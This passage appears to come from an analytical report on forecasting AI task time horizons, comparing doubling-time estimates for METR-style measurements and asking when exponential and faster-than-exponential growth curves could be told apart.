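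The argument that longer tasks need fewer new skills is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it. Someone could equally argue that a year-long project requires judgment that no number of week-long tasks would teach. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop, warns that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their dispute. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the recent acceleration will continue.

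Some impressive results would not count as a break. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks AI systems might do tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. If the horizon doubled every 129 days, it would reach about 70 hours by the end of the year, and if it doubled every 89 days, about 155. Both doubling times are estimates of the existing trend, and a 100-hour horizon would fall between the two results.

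One year is also too short to tell the curves apart, because the uncertainty in a time horizon is much larger than the difference between 8-fold and 10-fold growth. By November 2028 the gap should be large enough, with 64-fold growth on the ordinary exponential curve and at least 225-fold on the others. But even 64-fold growth from 16 hours would give a horizon of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, which is far beyond what METR's current tasks can measure.
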